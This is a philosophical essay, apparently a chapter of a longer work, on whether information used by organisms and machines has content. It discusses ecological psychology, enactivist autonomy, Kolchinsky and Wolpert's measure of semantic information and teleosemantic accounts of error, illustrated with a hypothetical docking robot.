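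Golonka and Wilson (2019), in *Ecological Representations*, instead borrow a definition from Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence: X designates Y relative to a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. By this definition, tau designates time to contact for a driver, because braking takes tau as input and so depends on that time. They conclude that such information can count as a representation, since it stands in for something the animal is not touching. But designation is a weaker notion than content. When the balloon inflates, the vehicle's behaviour depends on the inflation, so by the same definition tau would designate the inflation, and there would again be no error. A radical enactivist could accept that tau stands in for time to contact in this sense and still deny that it has accuracy conditions.

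### Is there information that nobody is using?

Van Dijk and colleagues hold that a pattern carries information only while someone is using it. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues disagree, and test the proposal with the enactive torch, a hand-held device that vibrates more strongly the closer it is to whatever it points at. Blindfolded people can use it to find their way round a room. A loud alarm might distract someone who is doing this, so that she walks into a chair even though the vibration had been growing stronger. If information exists only in use, the vibration carried no information about the chair, because she was not attending to it.

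Segundo-Ortin and colleagues disagree. They contrast the working torch with a broken one that vibrates equally at every distance. Only the working torch can give anyone information about the chair, they argue, and this is true whether or not anybody is paying attention. On their view, information depends on what a kind of organism can detect rather than on what an individual is doing. Patterns in electric fields are information for sharks, including sleeping sharks, but not for humans.

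*Usage, Coordination, and the Modality of Ecological Information*, a 2026 conference abstract, defends the usage-based account against the torch objection. It argues that the objection takes too narrow a view of use. On this view, using a pattern for an action partly means that the pattern would remain usable in similar circumstances, so the relevant use is a continuing practice of coordination with the surroundings rather than a single episode. The actions a pattern makes available depend on how the organism has successfully used it before. The vibration therefore specified the chair even while the walker ignored it, because she had an established practice of steering by such vibrations.

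This answers the case of the distracted walker, but a beginner picking up the torch has no such practice. The vibration covaries with distance as well for her as for an expert, which is why she can learn to use it. And if the torch breaks overnight, the vibration becomes useless even though the expert's history hasn't changed. The author allows for this by saying that a pattern remains usable only while certain background conditions hold. One of those conditions must be that the vibration still covaries with distance. So both sides need the covariation to explain why the torch works, but they disagree about whether to call it information before a practice has formed around it.

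If so, "for" refers to a use of the covariation, not to a second kind of information alongside it. The same tau can guide a driver's braking and a player's swing, and Segundo-Ortin and colleagues themselves say that different organisms can detect the same information and perceive different affordances.

The emphasis on use is still justified, because covariation alone does not determine which quantity is relevant. For a vehicle that always approaches at 10 metres a second, tau covaries with distance as exactly as it does with time, since the distance in metres is ten times tau in seconds. Only the vehicle's use of tau could make time, rather than distance, the relevant quantity.

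### A robot that brakes on tau

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example gives the docking robot a camera and a program that uses tau to control its braking, so that it meets its dock gently. The image of the dock expands for the robot as it would for an animal of the same size. Segundo-Ortin and colleagues define information in relation to organisms, and the robot is not one. But in their example, sharks differ from humans because they can detect electric fields, and a machine can have that ability too. If lawful covariation with something the system can detect is enough, the robot has what they call information about the time to contact. In their usage, "about" does not imply anything that could be true or false.

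On the usage-based account, the robot has information for braking as soon as it brakes on tau. This is less clear on the 2026 version, in which the agent's "practical commitment" to go on acting in certain ways unites separate performances into coordination. A fixed program will go on acting in the same way, but it is doubtful that this amounts to a commitment. The robot also has no history of use on its first run, yet it brakes as well then as on its hundredth.

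On either reading, the information is for an action, but nothing yet makes it information for the robot in the sense of serving the robot's own ends. Ecological psychologists say that an animal explores with a goal and detects information in relation to that goal, but they generally don't explain why the animal has the goal. That omission is harmless for a gannet hunting fish. The robot's goal, however, comes from its program. An engineer could change one line to make the robot speed up as tau shrinks and ram the dock, and tau would guide that action just as well.

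## The autonomy view: ends come from self-maintenance

Defenders of the autonomy view think that a signal is information for a system, in the sense of serving the system's own ends, only if something is at stake for that system. They think this is true only of self-maintaining systems, because the existence of such a system depends on what it does. A gannet, for example, will starve if it keeps misjudging its dives. A robot that keeps ramming its dock will need repairs, but it is hard to see why that would matter to the robot. Most defenders of the view are enactivists, but unlike Hutto and Myin they derive an organism's directedness from its present needs and not from its ancestors' history.

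### Jonas on the torpedo

The philosopher Hans Jonas made this case in a critique of cybernetics first published in 1953. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had held that a target-seeking torpedo's goal is intrinsic to it. Jonas replied that they had confused carrying out a purpose with having one. A torpedo has counterparts to sense organs and muscles, and feedback connects them. In an animal, he argued, want also connects sensing and moving. A fox follows a scent because it is hungry, and without hunger neither the scent nor the running would have a point.

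Jonas traced wanting back to metabolism. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings, which it can fail to do. Jonas concluded that an organism, unlike a machine, is concerned with its own existence.

His conclusion goes further than his premise. An organism must act to exist, but a candle flame must also keep burning to exist, and nobody thinks the flame is concerned about its existence. Later writers have tried to say which kind of dependence on its own activity gives a system ends, without assuming that the system feels anything.

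### Precariousness and adaptivity

Evan Thompson's main example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar has its chemical properties regardless of what is nearby, but it is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for the way an organism deals with its surroundings according to their significance for it. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami add in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that "attractant" cannot name a chemical property, because many different kinds of thing can attract a bacterium.

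Enactivists use two conditions to separate sense-making from mere feedback. The first is precariousness, which means that a process would run down without the rest of the network it belongs to, even if outside conditions stayed the same. A cell's membrane keeps in the enzymes that make the materials for the membrane, and each would soon fall apart without the other. Vakarelov, in *The cognitive agent*, contrasts the cell with a rock, which strong chemical bonds hold together. A rock lasts without doing anything, so it has no use for information. A cell has weak bonds and lasts by acting, so it can benefit from choosing its actions according to the state of its surroundings.

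The other condition is adaptivity, which Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced in 2005. He argued that self-maintenance alone distinguishes only between existing and not existing. A bacterium is alive in both a thin sugar solution and a rich one, so self-maintenance does not explain why the rich solution is better for it. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that push it towards the limit of what it can survive from changes that push it away from that limit, and it acts to slow or reverse the dangerous ones. Conditions can then be better or worse for the system while it is still alive.

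The docking robot has something close to adaptivity. Its circuit detects that the battery voltage is falling towards a limit, and the robot acts to reverse the fall. But the robot is not precarious, because its wheels and receivers stay intact without the battery. At the limit the robot only stops moving, and this matters because the engineer wants it to move. On the autonomy view, the beacon's signal is information for docking and serves the engineer's end, but it is not information for the robot, because the robot has no end of its own.

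### The control centre and the bacterium

One could object that the robot does depend on its own success, since it can only keep docking if it docks. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, answers this with the example of Britain's electricity control centre, which monitors millions of sensors and balances supply with demand to hold the grid at 400 kilovolts. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed at this, it would run on backup generators for a while and then stop. It therefore depends on its own activity in a weak sense.

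Nave points out that the centre's activity is needed only to keep that activity going. Its transistors and copper wires stay intact without power, and if somebody restores the supply, the centre carries on as before. A bacterium's parts also depend on its activity. Its enzymes and membrane are unstable, so metabolism has to keep repairing and replacing them. If a bacterium goes without energy for long enough, restoring the supply won't restart it, because the structure that would use the energy has disintegrated.

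Dormant organisms blur this contrast. A dried tardigrade (a microscopic animal) shows almost no metabolism and revives when it gets wet, and clinics keep human embryos frozen for years. While dormant, both resemble the robot with a flat battery. Nave could reply that the tardigrade built its own protective structures, that the embryos depend on somebody's freezer, and that both must resume metabolism before damage builds up. But a robot's copper wires also corrode eventually, so precariousness seems to be a matter of degree, with bacteria and robots far apart on the scale.

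Nave also uses the example against Ashby, who treats survival as stability. On his view, a pendulum and an animal differ only in complexity. She makes the same criticism of Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes organisms as keeping themselves in the states where one would expect to find them. She argues that if goals are just stable states, either everything has goals or nothing does.

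Nave rejects the usual enactivist definition of autonomy as a closed network of precarious processes, because the planet's water cycle is also a loop of interdependent processes and she does not think the weather has purposes. She defines autonomy instead in terms of constraints, which are structures that channel a flow of matter or energy, as a blood vessel channels blood. In an organism, these structures depend on one another for their production and repair. This idea underlies the organisational account of function, and she argues that only systems of this kind have their own existence as a goal.

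Her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) continues the argument and, according to the podcast publisher New Books Network, holds that feedback control and the free energy principle cannot explain living organisms. Enactivists still disagree about purposes. According to *Beyond Control* (2026), one side treats purposiveness as the core of their approach, while the other regards purposes as a pre-scientific crutch that the mathematics of dynamical systems will replace.

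### From staying alive to finding a toy

Most of what animals do has no immediate effect on whether they live. A child looking for a toy is pursuing a goal, but she will survive if she doesn't find it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to connect such goals in stages to self-maintenance.

On the autonomy view, the liver and lungs *dynamically presuppose* the heart's pumping, meaning that they can keep working only if the heart pumps. This dependence gives the heart its function and a standard for how fast it should pump at a given time. Similarly, someone who has hardly breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster.

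They argue that behaviour has its own self-maintaining organisation. Each time an animal acts out a habit, it strengthens the nerves and muscles that support the habit. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits depend on one another, some actions help to maintain the whole network and others damage it. Goals are temporary states of this network that constrain which actions the animal performs. They are nested, in that one goal serves another. Reaching for a cup may serve drinking, which serves the body. A goal can also serve several others, so the nesting need not form a single hierarchy.

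Behaviour is directed at a goal, on this account, if it meets three requirements:

- the animal starts the action in relation to the goal;
- while acting, it compensates for disturbances or tries another way;
- it ends the action in a way that depends on the goal, by registering success and moving on, persisting, or giving up.

The docking robot partly meets the second requirement when it corrects a swerve. It fails the third beside the heater, where it keeps pushing until its battery is flat without registering that it is not charging.

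Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a well-known mistake. An infant who has found a toy several times at place A watches somebody hide it at place B, and then reaches for A again. They describe this as a breakdown of coordination between the infant's goals and habits, which allows for error without assuming that the infant falsely represents the toy as being at A. They say they aim to explain the "teleo" side of teleosemantics, and they leave the semantic side open to different theories of intentionality.

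The two levels can conflict. A smoker's habits may support one another while damaging the lungs. If both the body and the network of habits set standards, an action can meet one standard and fail the other, and the theory needs an account of which one determines the smoker's own ends. It is also less clear that ends require metabolism, since a network of habits might in principle exist in something that is not alive.

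Froese and colleagues raise a more general objection. Suppose Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, and his wanting consists in constraints on the activity of his brain and body. If those constraints are enough to cause the climb, his ends seem to add nothing. Froese and colleagues therefore require that behaviour with an end be measurably different from behaviour without one, and that the difference not depend on physiology that is already sufficiently explained in physiological terms. They propose, while admitting that this is speculative, that ends appear as extra unpredictability in the body's activity.

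A defender of the organisational approach can accept the first half of this demand, because a system that rebuilds its own constraints behaves measurably differently from one that does not. The second half seems too strong, because ends may be like the temperature of a gas. Temperature consists in the motion of the gas's molecules, and the fact that this motion can be fully explained in its own terms does not make temperature redundant.

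### Anticipations that can be wrong

Mark Bickhard argues that the autonomy view can supply truth and falsity as well as ends and failures. He contrasts a candle flame, which has only one way of keeping itself going, with a bacterium, which has at least two. The bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises, and tumbles into a new direction when the concentration falls. Swimming on helps only in some conditions, so by swimming on, the bacterium presupposes that those conditions hold. If an experimenter replaces the sugar with saccharin, the bacterium may swim just as readily towards something it cannot use, and its presupposition is then false.

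Bickhard argues that in more complex animals, an internal state can indicate what would happen if the animal acted in a certain way. A frog's state might indicate that flicking its tongue would lead to eating. He defines the expected outcome as another internal state of the frog, not by a description of a fly, because a description would already have content. If the frog flicks its tongue and the expected state does not follow, the indication was wrong, and the frog itself can register the error. On Millikan's theory, by contrast, detecting the error requires knowledge of the frog's ancestors, which the frog lacks. Bickhard considers this a serious fault, because an animal must be able to detect its errors to learn from them.

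If he is right, a self-maintaining system can have information about the world as well as information for itself, because its anticipation is about what the world will allow and can turn out to be false. A radical enactivist would answer that a mismatch between an expected state and an actual one is only a failure. But the songbird has to change its singing to fit the stored song, whereas a frog that gets no meal, and learns from this, changes the indication. In that respect the indication works like Anscombe's inventory and not like her shopping list. The argument is weaker for the bacterium, which cannot discover that saccharin is not food.

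The engineer could also easily build in anticipation, by programming the docking robot to expect a charging current within two seconds of touching something. At the heater no current flows, so the robot records a mismatch, backs away and lowers its estimate that the dock is on that side. This robot anticipates, can be wrong and can detect that it is wrong. Bickhard would reply that the mismatch is an error only for the engineer, since nothing depends on it for the robot. But that reply concerns whose ends the error harms, and does not obviously rule out that the anticipation was false. Bickhard's argument may therefore show that a machine can have information about the world without having any information for itself, which is a conclusion he would not want.

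### Error without ancestors

Fabian Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2024) challenges theories that base content on functions but do without history. A similar dilemma arises for the organisational account when it tries to explain a false signal. A state can be false only if there is a standard that it fails to meet. If the standard is what the state contributes to this organism now, then the bacterium's response to saccharin seems to have no function at that moment, because swimming towards saccharin contributes nothing, and so there is no standard that the response fails to meet. If the standard is instead what such responses usually contribute, the theory has to appeal to earlier occasions or to other bacteria, which brings back history or something very like it.

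Mossio and colleagues' treatment of malfunction suggests one solution, which is to judge a failing heart valve against other systems that rely on a working one, whatever their ancestry. The theorist then has to explain why the patient belongs with these systems rather than with those that manage despite a failing valve.

Dynamic presupposition offers a better answer. When the heart fails, the liver and lungs still depend on its pumping and deteriorate without it. The standard for the heart therefore lies in what the rest of the body needs, even while the heart contributes nothing. Likewise, the bacterium swimming towards saccharin still needs fuel for its metabolism. On this account, an organism needs no ancestors for such standards to apply, but it must last long enough for its parts to sustain one another.

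This answer provides a standard of success, but it leaves the signal's content as unsettled as it was for Millikan, because the metabolism's needs don't determine whether the signal represents sugar, food or safe food. Bickhard can reply that the content is just that swimming on will help, but then the signal represents very little about the environment.

### Measuring the information a system needs

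Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a measure of the information that matters to a system's survival. They define this semantic information as the correlation between a system and its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. They want to avoid goals assigned by an outside observer, and they reject selection history because it does not apply to protocells or synthetic organisms.

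The method is to destroy the correlation between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system persists less well. For example, an experimenter could take many birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where, and move each one to a random part of the forest. Their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and after a year more of them would have died than if they had been left alone. Moving rocks around fields at random would hardly change how many crumble. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm sea would also be much the same after an hour.

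Formally, let *X* be the system and *Y* the environment, with a joint probability distribution at time 0. Full scrambling replaces it with a distribution in which each separately is as before but the two are independent:

$$p(x_0,y_0)\;\longrightarrow\;p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$$

Both versions then run until a chosen time *τ*. A viability function *V* measures how well the system has kept itself in existence by then. The value of the information is the difference

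$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

This gives the value of all the correlation together. To find out how much of it matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling, which makes the system unable to distinguish certain states of the environment. Among all the partial scramblings that leave viability unchanged, they choose the one that preserves the least mutual information. What remains is the amount of semantic information:

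$$S = \min_{\phi}\, I_{\phi}(X_0;Y_0)\quad\text{such that}\quad V_{\phi}=V_{\text{actual}}$$

where *φ* is a rule for merging states of the environment.

In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely, and the agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where it is. That is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step, so it can reach food in the three middle places without moving. It needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or somewhere in between:

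$$-(0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.2)\approx 1.37\text{ bits}$$

About 59% of what the agent knows is therefore semantic information, and the rest makes no difference to its survival.

### The measure applied to the docking robot

The docking robot is a simpler case if we take viability to be the probability of survival, where surviving means still having charge at the end of the day. Suppose the robot has enough charge for one trip, the dock is equally likely to be on either side, and the sensor picks the correct side 90% of the time. The robot also perfectly records whether the walls are white or green, and the two colours are equally likely and independent of the dock's location.

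| What the experimenter scrambles | Correlation destroyed | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 90% |
| The record of wall colour | 1 bit | 90% |
| The sensor's readings | 0.53 bits | 50% |
| Both | 1.53 bits | 50% |

The signal raises the chance of survival by 40 percentage points, while the record of wall colour has no effect on it, even though the record matches the world perfectly and contains nearly twice as many bits. Preserving a 90% chance of survival requires at least the sensor's 0.53 bits of correlation, so the amount of semantic information is 0.53 bits.

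If the engineer swaps the wires, the robot usually turns the wrong way. It survives 10% of the time with its readings and 50% of the time when they are scrambled, so the value of the information is minus 40 percentage points. The amount of information is still 0.53 bits, because the measure counts every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms the robot. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that semantic information should be able to misrepresent the world, and that it does so when its value is negative.

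This kind of error is strange because it belongs to an arrangement as a whole, not to a particular reading. When the correctly wired robot drives to the heater, its information still has positive value on average, so by this test there is no misrepresentation.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also assign content to individual states of a system. A state's content is the probability it gives to each state of the environment, after they scramble the correlations that do not affect the system's self-maintenance. A reading of "left" therefore has the content "dock on the left with probability 0.9, on the right with probability 0.1". Like the informational content in Shea and colleagues' games, this content cannot be false because it rules out no possibility.

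A defender could use another of their quantities, which measures how much more or less often a reading and a position occur together than they would by chance. For a correct reading it is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, and for an incorrect one it is log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −2.32 bits. A negative value shows that a reading was misleading, which is not the same as being false, because a true report can also mislead.

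This theory therefore does not cleanly separate "for" from "about." Kolchinsky and Wolpert select information by its use in keeping a system in existence, but it is information the system has about its environment, and they assign it content.

#### Viability as low entropy

Survival probability is a simplification. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a measure of this kind, but their own definition of viability is the negative entropy of the system's states at time *τ*:

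$$V = \sum_{x} p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau)$$

They reason that there are vastly more ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms into something dead than into a living bacterium. A system that could be in any of many states is therefore unlikely to be in one of the few in which it is alive.

This definition can give the wrong answer for the robot. If we count just two states, charged and flat, the correctly wired robot has a viability of −0.47 bits, and scrambling lowers it to −1. But the robot with swapped wires, which is flat 90% of the time, also scores −0.47. It is just as predictable, so its readings appear to be good for it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in a viable state. They also require anyone who groups states, as we did with "charged" and "flat", to add the entropy within each group. This correction is very large for an organism, since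 a dead body decays into disorder. It is much smaller for the robot, whose parts stay where they are when the battery runs out. The entropy measure works well for precarious systems and badly for others, which gives some support to the enactivists' claim that a flat battery is not a kind of death.

### Foragers and synthetic cells

The measure is hard to apply to complicated systems because it requires the probabilities of all joint states of the system and its environment. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, simplified it for a simulated forager. The forager moves at constant speed, burns fuel and dies when the fuel runs out. It detects food within a distance *R*, turns towards it and collects it within a smaller distance *r*. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime. They made the sensor noisier in 200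 steps and ran 10,000 simulations at each step.

A little noise made almost no difference, and beyond a certain point lifetimes fell steeply. Geometry explains why. In the simulations *R* was four times *r*, so a forager that set off up to about 14.5 degrees in the wrong direction would still pass close enough to collect the food. The information that a sighting has to provide is then

$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{\sin^{-1}(r/R)} = \log_2\frac{3.142}{0.253}\approx 3.6\text{ bits}$$

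A more accurate sensor provides more bits, but the extra bits are of almost no use. The threshold is the same for fast and slow foragers and for several ways of searching. A blind forager does not die at once, because it runs into some food by chance. By the paper's formula, a blind forager that starts with half a tank and moves at the speed used in the main simulations lasts as long as it would on 0.83 of a full tank if it found no food.

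Information beyond 3.6 bits is only nearly worthless, because even slight noise makes the forager travel a little further, which shortens its life a little. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires viability to stay exactly the same. Taken strictly, it would make all of a perfect sensor's information semantic, and in this model a perfect sensor provides infinitely many bits. The figure of 3.6 bits depends on ignoring small losses, which is sensible but requires somebody to decide which losses are small.

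The forager is also no more precarious than the docking robot. It has a tank, a sensor and a rule for steering, but nothing in the model builds or repairs its body. Sowinski and colleagues call its viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from the dynamics of the forager and its environment rather than from an outside standard, but they themselves chose to count an empty tank as death.

The problem is clearer in work on synthetic cells, which are artificial chemical systems with some of the abilities of living cells. Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023), in *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, simulate synthetic cells that detect a molecule from cancer cells and respond by making a drug that kills them. Del Moro and Magarini (2024), in *Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells' Knowledge of the Environment*, measure the information that such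 a system needs to keep functioning, and treat functioning as a proxy for existing. That may be a fair proxy for a living cell, but failing to release its drug does not bring a synthetic cell any closer to falling apart. The end here is the patient's recovery, so the information measured is for an action that serves somebody else.

### Applying the measure to things that are not alive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert intend the measure to apply to any physical system, and they suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. They concede that the scientist chooses the viability function, the boundary between system and environment, the starting distribution and the timescale. These choices affect the result. For example, the docking robot's signal makes no difference to its viability over one minute, because even a low battery lasts longer than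 that, or over a thousand years, because no robot will still be running. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) likewise notes that the result strictly depends on when one computes viability. In *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which applies the idea to a model planet, the first step is to decide which parts of the planet count as the agent.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that viability is less arbitrary than other goals because it is defined for every physical system and because a system must continue to exist to pursue almost any goal. They also propose choosing the boundaries and timescales that maximise semantic information. This would make the choice systematic, but the system it picks out might not be an agent.

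Even their rock example depends on which rocks one considers. Suppose soft rocks survive mainly in dry caves and hard rocks on beaches, because the sea has already destroyed the soft ones there. A rock's hardness then correlates with its surroundings. If an experimenter shuffles the rocks, many soft ones end up on beaches and crumble, so viability falls. By the definition, the rocks had semantic information about where they were. Yet the rocks don't use this correlation to do anything, which is why Vakarelov could say that they don't need information.

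The measure also seems to find too little semantic information in some systems. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) points out that a neural network can have a semantic component without the intrinsic connection to viability that organisms have, and proposes a measure of causal power that applies to both living and non-living systems. An engineer could use such a measure to find which signals in a network affect its output. It would identify information for an action without implying that the action serves an end of the network's own.

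A defender of the autonomy view can keep Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure by applying it only to precarious, adaptive systems. This excludes the rocks, the forager and the docking robot. But the measure then no longer explains why some systems have ends. The defender has to assume that they do, and can use the measure only to calculate how much information they need to achieve them.

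## Does a tracking function bring conditions of accuracy?

All sides can say that the docking robot fails when it goes to the heater, but they disagree about whether any signal in the robot was false. Hutto and Myin write that biological normativity "does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy". On their view, a mechanism with a tracking function is there to respond to some feature of the world, and it can only do this well or badly.

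Their argument has four steps:

1. A tracking function sets a standard of success and failure.
2. A state has content only if a standard of truth or accuracy applies to it.
3. A standard of success and failure does not yield a standard of truth or accuracy.
4. A tracking function therefore does not give a state content.

Defenders of teleosemantics accept the first two steps, which follow from what functions and content are. Step 3 may mean only that success and truth are different standards, so that a system can fail without any of its signals being false. Or it may mean that no facts about what makes a system succeed could determine when its signals are true. The argument needs this stronger claim, because one thing can determine another without being identical to it, as the length of a square's side determines its area.

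### Working properly and getting things right

John Haugeland gave an influential reason for step 3 in 1998. He distinguished "functioning properly (under the proper conditions) as an information carrier" from getting things right, and argued that biology can supply only the first.

Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, quotes Haugeland's main example. A species of insect-eating bird lives where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not, and it has evolved a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow ones. A healthy bird in good light rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because the response can mean only what normally triggers it. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe another part of the example, in which red and green stripes on edible butterflies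 also trigger the detector in every bird. One bird can be abnormal for its species, but Haugeland thought that a whole species could not be wrong, generation after generation, in treating stripes as yellow.

He made a similar demand of social practices. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes his condition that people must be able to report something properly by their community's standards and still get it wrong.

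Haugeland's butterfly example shows less than he thought, because his claim that the response means whatever normally sets it off is already a theory of content, based on the signal's producer. On a theory based on the signal's user, the response represents poison, because avoiding a butterfly helped the birds' ancestors when the butterfly was poisonous. The response is then false of the harmless yellow butterfly, and the whole species is wrong about the striped ones. Selection could preserve that mistake for the same reason it could preserve the vervets' false alarms.

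Toribio also thinks that Haugeland went too far. Suppose an optical illusion makes her see ten steps outside her house instead of twelve, and she falls. Her eyes and brain have worked normally, but she has misrepresented the steps. She calls this *mindless misrepresentation* and says that the bird's error is of the same kind. In her view, biological theories cannot explain *cognitive error*, for which the thinker is answerable. For example, a trained logician might know that London is larger than Paris and that Paris is larger than St Louis, yet assert that St Louis is larger than London. We can ask for his reasons and say that he should have done better. He would be wrong even if nothing he ever did depended on the size of St Louis.

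But being answerable for an error is different from being in error. Toribio was wrong about the number of steps, though nobody would blame her for her fall. Her distinction therefore supports teleosemantics here, unless mindless misrepresentation is just failure at a task. She gives us reason to suspect that it is when she says that the rightness of the bird's signal consists in its success in the task.

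### Three failures of the docking robot

Whether truth and success can be separated is easier to judge in the robot. Suppose again that its circuits have the functions that the engineer intended, and consider three runs:

- The wire to the right receiver has snapped. The dock is on the right, but the left receiver picks up a little scattered infrared and gives the only reading. The robot turns left and keeps circling until its battery is flat.
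- Every part is sound, but a heater on the left gives off more infrared than the dock on the right. The robot drives to the heater.
- The dock is on the left and the robot reaches it. The dock's beacon runs on its own battery, but the charger has lost its power, so the robot gets no charge.

As before, a stronger left reading means "stronger infrared on the left" on a producer-based theory like Neander's, and "dock on the left" on a user-based theory like Millikan's.

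| Run | Broken part in the robot? | First left reading, producer-based theory | First left reading, user-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapped wire | Yes | False | False |
| Heater | No | True | False |
| Dock without power | No | True | True if the motor circuit is there to reach the dock; false if it is there to get a charge |

Papineau's notion of a specific function favours "true" for the last entry, because the most immediate thing the motor circuit is supposed to achieve is contact with the dock. It achieved that, and the fault is in the charger. Millikan's requirement that the producer be sensitive to evidence of what a signal represents is less helpful. The receivers cannot detect whether the charger has power, but they also cannot tell a dock from a heater, so if we excluded power from the content for that reason, we would have to exclude the dock too.

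If the reading is true in the third run, a true signal can lead to failure. A broken part can also produce a true signal. The robot with the snapped wire goes in circles, so the dock is on its left about half the time, and the left reading is true at those times. Mann and Pain hold that a theory of content should explain such accidental correctness as well as error.

The weaker version of step 3 is therefore right, but it does not undermine teleosemantics. On a user-based theory, the truth of a signal is only one of the conditions that normally explain success, so an action can fail even when the signal is true. Toribio's account of mindless misrepresentation needs the same correction, because without it the dead charger would make the robot's reading wrong.

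### A mapping instead of a correlation

Hutto and Myin argue for the stronger version from the premise that covariation has no conditions of accuracy. Adding a function, they say, produces a state that is supposed to covary with something, but that state is still not true or false. Mann and Pain reply that this may describe Dretske's and Neander's theories but not Millikan's. Her theory relies on the rule that pairs each signal with a state of the world. That rule depends on how the signal's producer and user are fitted to each other.

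The heater case shows how such a rule differs from a correlation. A 90% correlation between the readings and the dock allows for some runs like this one, so this run does not contradict the correlation. The rule, however, applies to each reading separately. It pairs this reading with a dock on the left, and there is no dock there. *The Evolution of Normative Systems* makes the general claim that the rules of adapted design specify truth conditions for signals.

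One can still object, as Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla do, that the rule gives only the conditions under which a response works, and that truth requires something more. Mann and Pain complain that neither says what else is required. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't prove that nothing else is.

Haugeland did suggest an ingredient, which is that anyone who represents an object must be committed to its having coherent features that change only in consistent ways. People show this commitment when they expect independent tests to agree, for example when they determine a butterfly's colour by looking, by using a colorimeter or by analysing its skin chemically. Mann and Pain answer that the commitment might rest on functions acquired through learning or cultural evolution, but they don't work out how such functions would produce it. Haugeland's standard is also very demanding, and it may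 describe what scientists and other careful thinkers do rather than what any accurate state requires.

### Coextensive descriptions

Hutto and Myin's second requirement is that a state with content must present its target in a particular way, which philosophers call *intensionality*, with an "s". *Intelligence involves intensionality* (Zipoli Caiani, 2022) illustrates this with Jocasta, who is both the Queen of Thebes and the mother of Oedipus. The two descriptions are coextensive, meaning they apply to exactly the same things, but Oedipus married her only under the first. Hutto and Myin hold that biology supplies only the target, not a way of presenting it.

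Mann and Pain think that a theory of content need not meet this demand. In their example, Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested, but he is upset when the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved neighbour, has died. Fred does not know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. One explanation is that his two beliefs differ in content because they present the man differently. Millikan instead holds that Fred has two mental structures, which she calls *unicepts*, for keeping track of the man. One is connected to the name "Twain" and the novels, and the other to the name "Clemens" and the man on the street. The two beliefs have the same truth condition, but they have different effects because they use different unicepts.

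Mann and Pain also report that Hutto and Myin accept H. D. Muller's idea of content without modes of presentation as workable. It is hard to see how Hutto and Myin can accept this and also require every state with content to be intensional.

However, Millikan's solution does not cover every pair of descriptions. "Twain" and "Clemens" always name the same man, so Fred's beliefs are true or false together. But "the dock" and "the strongest source of infrared" can pick out different things, for example when somebody turns on a heater, so the two contents have different truth conditions. Unicepts do not determine which of them the robot's reading has. A defender of teleosemantics can therefore reject the demand for intensionality but must still choose between descriptions that sometimes pick out different things. This is the same indeterminacy problem as in the frog and bacteria cases, and the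 demand for truth conditions is enough to raise it.

Zipoli Caiani argues that radical enactivists themselves need intensionality to explain basic intelligent behaviour. Someone pouring a drink responds to how much liquid there is and how much the glass holds, but ignores the smell. He thinks we can't explain such purposive and flexible behaviour without saying how the agent presents the goal and the surroundings. But he claims only that the explanation has to attribute modes of presentation, and leaves open whether they are real states of the agent. Responding to some features and not others also doesn't seem to require modes of presentation. A docking robot that records the colour of the walls can ignore it while steering simply because nothing connects that record to the motors.

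### Between reflex and belief

Simple organisms may do more than react to stimuli even if they have no content. In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) rejects the assumption that agency presupposes cognition, which forces us to treat a bacterium as either an automaton or a thinker. He argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. For Fulda, agency is an organism's capacity to respond to affordances in its overall behaviour, and it comes in degrees.

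This gives radical enactivists a kind of agent that can succeed or fail without believing anything. It doesn't support step 3, though, because such an agent could still contain signals with conditions of accuracy.

Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, also arranges organisms on a scale, but he thinks every point on it involves content. He ranks them by how far into the future their states are directed, from seconds, minutes or hours in simple organisms to years in people who make plans. Some strains of wild yeast, for instance, prefer glucose to galactose. When glucose begins to fall, they start the resource-intensive process of preparing to digest galactose, up to 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. Sims takes the yeast's internal state to represent the coming lack of glucose, whereas one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu signals would describe only how things are now. The state is inaccurate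 if a small dip triggers the process while glucose remains abundant.

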